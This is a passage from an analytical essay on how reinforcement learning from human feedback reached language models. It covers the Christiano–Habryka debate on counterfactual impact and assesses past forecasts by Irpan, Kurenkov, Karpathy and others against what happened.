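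All these remedies depended on learning from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Christiano spoke to, and many safety researchers, thought this was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might fail later. Christiano set out to show that it was practical. The original idea was to simulate the human feedback with a program, as Nguyen and colleagues did for translation in 2017, but Dario Amodei, Christiano's manager, argued that real human feedback would be more convincing.

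This motive probably made the group more persistent. A translation team that gained nothing from user ratings could return to its reference translations, but Christiano's group was studying human judgement itself. It kept going after the unpromising LSTM prototype of 2017 and through long delays. Christiano had hoped to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018 and an early version of amplification by the end of that year. Both schedules were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. He had also expected debate and similar methods to start working with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and later estimated that he was off by about two orders of magnitude.

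Persistence would have achieved little without OpenAI's resources. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler used a similar design in 2018 but had judgements of only 800 translations. A year later, OpenAI could pay for tens of thousands of choices and had GPT-2 to train on them. Academic teams also had to write more of their own software because no good open-source framework existed in 2018, as Keneshloo and colleagues complained.

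### Would others have done it anyway?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued with Christiano over his 2023 post. Habryka thought the safety researchers' work had made ChatGPT a commercial success and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. If other companies would soon have developed the method anyway, the safety researchers had done little to speed up that race.

Christiano argued that somebody was bound to apply reinforcement learning to language models. OpenAI's group started before the method mattered commercially, and he said that without them "it would have got done later when it mattered". He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who turned to language models after GPT-3, would have tried this method or something equally good. If companies had not adopted it, Christiano thought the most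 likely reason would be that cruder alternatives worked just as well.

Habryka replied that Schulman was a poor example, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had argued that the work would speed up commercial AI. Better evidence would be a team at another organisation that had developed RLHF without close ties to Christiano, but Habryka saw none. Between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI. Habryka put the gap between the two releases at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, from May 2020 to November 2022, which strengthens the argument.

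Habryka also described RLHF as almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. That was wrong, because ChatGPT had a newer base model and had trained on written conversations. Christiano gave more weight to the chat format, the easy access and the public's ignorance of how good language models had become.

Habryka later pointed to Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, though this was an outsider's guess, and Habryka considered the result commercially unviable. Another participant blamed poor training data, pointing out that Sydney repeated itself in ways that two earlier models, also trained without RLHF, did not. Habryka agreed this was plausible but remained sceptical. One commenter suggested that RLHF might do little to improve a model's good answers but more to prevent bad ones. If so,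 RLHF could determine whether a company is willing to release a product, even if it hardly changes average quality.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the size of ChatGPT's effect. Habryka guessed that it had added $10 billion to AI investment, out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano first called this unreasonable, then accepted it as an increase of 2–5%. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought very advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks.

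### The other laboratories, 2019 to 2022

DeepMind is the best test of the two positions. It announced Gopher, its first language model larger than GPT-3, in December 2021. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, it published a version of Gopher trained with human preferences to support its answers with quotations. That September, it published a second system trained to avoid harmful replies. Lambert and colleagues cite both as examples of RLHF for specific goals. Habryka's claim that only Anthropic had followed OpenAI was therefore mistaken, since DeepMind had also done so only about three months after announcing a suitable model.

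DeepMind's work was not independent of OpenAI's, however. Its researchers had worked with OpenAI on the 2017 experiments with games and robots, and one of them, Jan Leike, led a 2018 paper that proposed reward models as a general approach to AI safety. Irving had since moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he worked on both of the 2022 systems. Anthropic's ties to OpenAI were just as close, since Amodei co-founded Anthropic.

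Google's main laboratory instead trained LaMDA, its chatbot of early 2022, on human ratings without reinforcement learning. The model wrote several possible replies, predicted how people would rate each one, discarded those that seemed unsafe and picked the best of the rest. This supports Christiano's view that companies had workable alternatives. But Google did not release LaMDA as a general product before ChatGPT, so its commercial value remained untested.

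Teams without ties to Christiano, such as Kreutzer's and Böhm's, also trained text generators on learned models of human judgement, but none applied the method to a large general-purpose model. Very few organisations had such a model before 2022, so the lack of an independent RLHF system is weak evidence that nobody else would have built one.

Christiano is therefore probably right that the method would have reached large language models without OpenAI's safety group. Habryka is also right that the group's influence extended well beyond OpenAI, and it probably made this happen sooner. How much sooner is unclear, because every laboratory could read the group's results after 2017, so no one can observe how long the others would have taken without them.

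## Whether the take-off could have been predicted

Before reinforcement learning succeeded with language models, several researchers wrote about what it lacked. Most identified a real obstacle, but they were less accurate about how to overcome it, and hardly anyone predicted when reinforcement learning would succeed.

### The right problem, often with the wrong remedy

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) reported telling anyone who asked that reinforcement learning could not solve their problem, and estimated that this answer was right at least 70% of the time. Even on the toy task of balancing a simulated pendulum, three of Irpan's ten training runs failed, although they differed only in their random starting points, and Irpan still counted this result as working.

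Irpan found that reinforcement learning's successes shared some helpful conditions. Experience was easy to generate and almost unlimited, someone had simplified the problem, two copies of the agent could compete, and the reward was clear and hard to game. Where no such reward existed, frequent partial rewards helped. Text was easy to generate but had no good reward, and Irpan used the garbled Salesforce summary as an example. R1-Zero later met three of the five conditions, because samples were plentiful, the problems were limited to ones with checkable answers, and a program could reward correct answers.

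Irpan also listed nine ways the field might progress. Four of them describe the later success with language models fairly well: using reinforcement learning only for fine-tuning, learning the reward from people, transferring skills between tasks, and starting from good prior knowledge. But a list of nine possibilities without probabilities will usually include some that come true. Irpan hoped the prior knowledge would come from meta-learning, in which a system practises on many tasks so that it can learn new ones faster. The essay ends with "ask me again in a few years", and InstructGPT appeared four years later.

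That July, Andrey Kurenkov, a graduate student, made prior knowledge the central issue in *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw*, an article in The Gradient. Kurenkov compared the usual method to learning a board game without being told how to win. A person would ask for the rules or remember similar games. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go from scratch, needed millions of games to reach a level that most people reach almost at once.

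Kurenkov's remedy, in The Gradient's *How to fix reinforcement learning*, was meta-learning together with zero-shot learning, in which a system follows instructions for a task it has never practised. Pretrained language models later became good at following instructions, so Kurenkov had identified a useful ability but not where it would come from. The same magazine offered a clue. Its *Perspectives* section published Kurenkov's first essay on July 8, 2018, the same day as Sebastian Ruder's "NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived". (NLP is natural language processing, and ImageNet is the photo collection on which vision researchers pretrained networks that they then reused for other tasks.)

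A year later, Choshen and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning helps translation only where the model is already nearly right. This implies that the method should start to work once pretraining gets models close enough. They did not draw that inference, and warned that the weaknesses "may ultimately prevent" the methods from being useful. They proposed better exploration, for example by sampling from a more exploratory policy than the one being trained, or by adding noise to the network's parameters. R1-Zero instead sampled from the model being trained, without adding parameter noise, and relied on pretraining to supply sensible alternatives.

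The closest prediction came from Kiegeland and Kreutzer in June 2021. They saw potential for reinforcement learning in translation where there are rewards but no references, and where "models can be pretrained on existing data". Many customer requests to InstructGPT fit this description, as do mathematics problems with an answer key but no worked solution. OpenAI had already published its successful results on summarization by then, so Kiegeland and Kreutzer's statement was a forecast only for mathematics, which they did not mention.

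### Christiano's schedule

Christiano's target for language models was the first half of 2018. The first results on GPT-2 came out in September 2019, about 27 months after the mid-2017 prototype. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he judged his timelines for language models about 2.5 times too optimistic. This is consistent with his target, because dividing 27 months by 2.5 gives about 11 months, and 11 months after the prototype falls in the first half of 2018.

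His error about the model size needed for debate was much larger, a factor of about 100. That is hard to convert into years, because OpenAI's largest language model grew about a hundredfold in the 15 months between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but developers did not keep up that pace. Even a correct forecast of the necessary size would therefore not have given a date.

### One month before o1

In August 2024 Karpathy, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, argued in *RLHF is just barely RL* that training on human preferences hardly counted as reinforcement learning. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, had trained on the real objective, winning. Karpathy imagined training it instead with a reward model based on 100,000 human judgements of which board position looked better. He argued that the program would soon have found bad positions that the reward model scored highly. One month before OpenAI announced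 o1, he wrote that nobody had yet convincingly achieved production-grade reinforcement learning with real rewards on a language model "in an open domain, at scale".

The statement was not strictly wrong, because the clearest evidence for o1 came from mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Karpathy also predicted that whoever solved the reward problem could run the kind of training that had produced AlphaGo, and this was a good description of what followed. But the post was a misleading guide to timing, because it concentrated on the hardest tasks. The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM* quotes Karpathy's four examples: summarising an article, answering a vague question about installing software, telling a joke, and rewriting Java code in Python. The last could already be checked automatically, since a program can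 run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. Scoring the other three still depends largely on a trained judge.

Outsiders also had little evidence of what the laboratories were doing. *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses*, an essay written after o1's release, recounts stories from the year before that leading laboratories launched several copies of a large reinforcement learning run at once and kept only those that did not crash. The stories are second-hand and may concern training on human feedback rather than on checked answers. If they are accurate, published papers were a poor guide to how much effort the laboratories were putting into the method.

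The table scores each statement against what happened.

| Statement | Obstacle | Remedy | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's plan, 2017 | Partly right | Right | Too early by a factor of 2.5 |
| Irpan, February 2018 | Right | Four of nine possibilities | "A few years" |
| Kurenkov, July 2018 | Right | Partly right | None |
| Choshen and colleagues, July 2019 | Right | Wrong | None |
| Kiegeland and Kreutzer, June 2021 | Right | Right | None |
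| Karpathy, August 2024 | Right | None | None |

These statements are remembered partly because they came true, so this record looks better than it should. Other well-informed people thought other things mattered more. In 2016 Clark considered environments more important than static datasets. Irpan quotes an older comment by Karpathy, from his time at OpenAI, that reinforcement learning suffers from too little feedback, not from a lack of powerful representations. That was reasonable for networks trained from scratch, but for text, a better starting model mattered most.

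### Other methods that had to wait

Hooker (2020) argued in *The Hardware Lottery* that ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. Hooker's main example is neural networks. Hooker dates backpropagation, the standard way to train them, to 1963, and its use with deep networks for images to 1989. Yet most researchers came to see deep networks as promising only about three decades after the main parts were in place. Ordinary processors worked through instructions one at a time and repeatedly had to wait for data from memory, while a neural network needs huge numbers of simple multiplications at once.

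By the early 1980s, researchers had written essays calling for the massively parallel hardware they lacked. Several groups built special machines, but without a consumer market they could not afford to keep improving them. The video game market eventually funded the development of suitable chips, graphics processors. The earliest studies Hooker cites on repurposing these chips date from 2004. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same with two cores and four graphics processors.

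Reinforcement learning for text also had to wait for better pretrained models, which other people were developing for their own reasons. But it was not held back by a poor fit with the available hardware, since REINFORCE runs on the same chips as maximum-likelihood training and uses mostly the same multiplications.

*GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) disputes *The Hardware Lottery*, arguing that hardware does not arbitrarily determine which techniques succeed, and that successful ones adapt general principles of intelligence to the available hardware. On this view, fewer good ideas go unused. Hooker's example of an idea that hardware may be holding back today is capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition from 2017, which run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips specialised for neural networks. Nobody knows how well they would have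 performed on hardware built for them, and Hooker acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to settle.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to develop algorithms for new hardware before it is widely available. But early work can be wasted. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but could not get parts made precisely enough, and inventors had to rediscover the main ideas a century later. Early work on reinforcement learning for text was luckier, because OpenAI combined the KL penalty of Jaques and colleagues and the reward models of Christiano and colleagues with GPT-2 when they were only two or three years old.

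In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) drew a more confident rule from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Building human knowledge into a system helps at first but later holds it back, and general methods that use growing computing power eventually do better. Hand-written rewards for chatbots are an example of the early approach, and R1-Zero is an example of the general methods. But someone following the rule would also have backed adversarial text generation, which learned its reward from data, and agents that learned games from scratch. The rule also gives no dates for when general methods will succeed. By Sutton's account, the pattern seen in computer chess appeared in Go 20 years later.

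Hooker was much less sure in 2020 that scale would keep improving models. Nearly doubling the parameters of one image model had raised its accuracy by less than two percentage points, and training GPT-3 had cost an estimated $12 million. Hooker compared scaling up to building "a ladder to the moon". Language models have since improved enormously with more computing power, so a small gain on one image test was a poor guide to the effect of scale elsewhere.

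### Four signs, applied to nine cases

These statements and histories suggest four signs that a stalled method may soon work. The first, from the history of graphics processors, is that someone has identified a missing ingredient and it is improving for other reasons. The second, from Sutton, is that gains grow with model size or the amount of computing. The third, a weaker form of Choshen and colleagues' condition, is that the system already succeeds some of the time. The fourth, which both Irpan and Karpathy emphasised, is a trustworthy reward or, for methods without rewards, a trustworthy measure of success.

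The table applies the signs using only what an outsider could have known at the time. A method counts as having taken off if it became standard in its field within five years.

| Case and date | Ingredient improving | Gains grow with size | Some success | Trustworthy reward | Took off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, 1990 | No | Unknown | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neural networks, 2009 | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes |
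| Search and learning in Go, 1997 | Yes | In chess | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training on checked answers, 2016 | Yes | Unknown | No | Yes | No |
| Training translators on BLEU, 2018 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Adversarial text generation, 2018 | Yes | Unknown | Yes | No | No |
| Human feedback for text, 2018 | Yes | Unknown | Yes | No | Yes |
| Capsule networks, 2019 | No | Unknown | Yes | Yes | No |
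| Training on checked answers, August 2024 | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether gains grow with model size is the least useful sign in practice, because someone usually has to pay for large experiments to find out. DeepSeek reported only after o1's release that its smaller models had failed where larger ones succeeded. Human feedback is a partial exception, because Stiennon and colleagues showed in 2020, two years before InstructGPT, that larger reward models predict preferences better.

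Suppose a forecaster had predicted a take-off whenever the other three signs were all present. The forecaster would have been right in seven of the nine cases, including two take-offs (neural networks in 2009 and checked answers in 2024). The two errors would have been a false alarm (Go) and a missed take-off (human feedback). A forecaster who always answered "no" would have been right in six cases.

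The missing ingredient alone predicts all three take-offs but also gives four false alarms. In 2018 it could not distinguish human feedback from BLEU training or adversarial text generation, because all three could benefit from better starting models. Adversarial generation also looked promising because the number of papers was rising and its poems often passed for human work. The only sign against it was that its reward was unreliable and kept changing.

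The reward is also why the rule misses human feedback. In 2018 eBay's star ratings had just proved useless, and there were few reliable human judgements of text. OpenAI's reward models were never fully trustworthy either, as the over-optimization experiments showed, but they were good enough for a short period of training with a KL penalty. A forecaster could loosen the last sign to allow for this, but BLEU had also helped a little when training stayed close to the original model, so the looser rule might produce a new false alarm.

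The count depends on the choice of cases and dates. Counting Go from 2012 instead of 1997 would turn the false alarm into a success, because AlphaGo beat a leading professional in 2016. Most of the cases are also famous, and including the many methods that disappeared without a written history would probably add false alarms. Since the signs come partly from the same cases, a fair test needs methods whose outcome is still unknown. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests one, text diffusion, which gradually refines a whole passage instead of writing one token at a time. It warns that researchers may neglect the method because hardware increasingly favours Transformers. If suitable hardware is the missing ingredient and is not improving, the rule predicts no take-off. However, many text diffusion models are themselves Transformers, so hardware may not be the obstacle.

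### How well anyone can forecast research

AI researchers have begun to measure how predictable their field is. For *PRESCIENCE*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected about 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025 and tested forecasts for the second year, which began a few weeks after OpenAI announced o1 and included the publication of DeepSeek-R1.

In one task, a language model read the titles and abstracts of the earlier papers that had most influenced a future paper, then wrote the title and abstract it expected. Another model graded the result's similarity to the real paper from 1 to 10. The best system, a GPT-5 agent that could search the earlier literature, averaged 5.86. Submitting one of the influential papers unchanged would have scored 4.31. The task was easier than real forecasting because the model was given the influential papers, and nobody knows in advance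 which papers a future discovery will build on.

Another task was to predict how the share of papers on each of 202 topics would change from the first year to the second. The best simple method, based on the citation records of the authors working on each topic, explained 17% of the variation, and a straight-line extrapolation explained 15%. A forecast based on recent citations had the highest correlation with the real changes (0.61), but its estimates of their size were so far off that its errors were much larger than those of the straight-line extrapolation.

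Forecasts for individual papers were also rough. Predicted citation counts after 12 months correlated with the real counts at 0.44 at most. Systems also ranked earlier papers by how often later work would build on them together with a given new paper. The best system scored 0.38, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Ajith and colleagues also had models generate a year of imaginary papers. These were less varied than the real ones and grew less novel as the year went on, which limits their use for predicting a change of direction.

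All these forecasts cover about a year, whereas reinforcement learning for text took four to ten years to succeed. Even a one-year forecast would have been difficult. In the survey of data-efficient reinforcement learning for language models, extending a straight line through the yearly paper counts for 2022 to 2024 gives 10 papers for 2025, but the survey lists 109 for that year.
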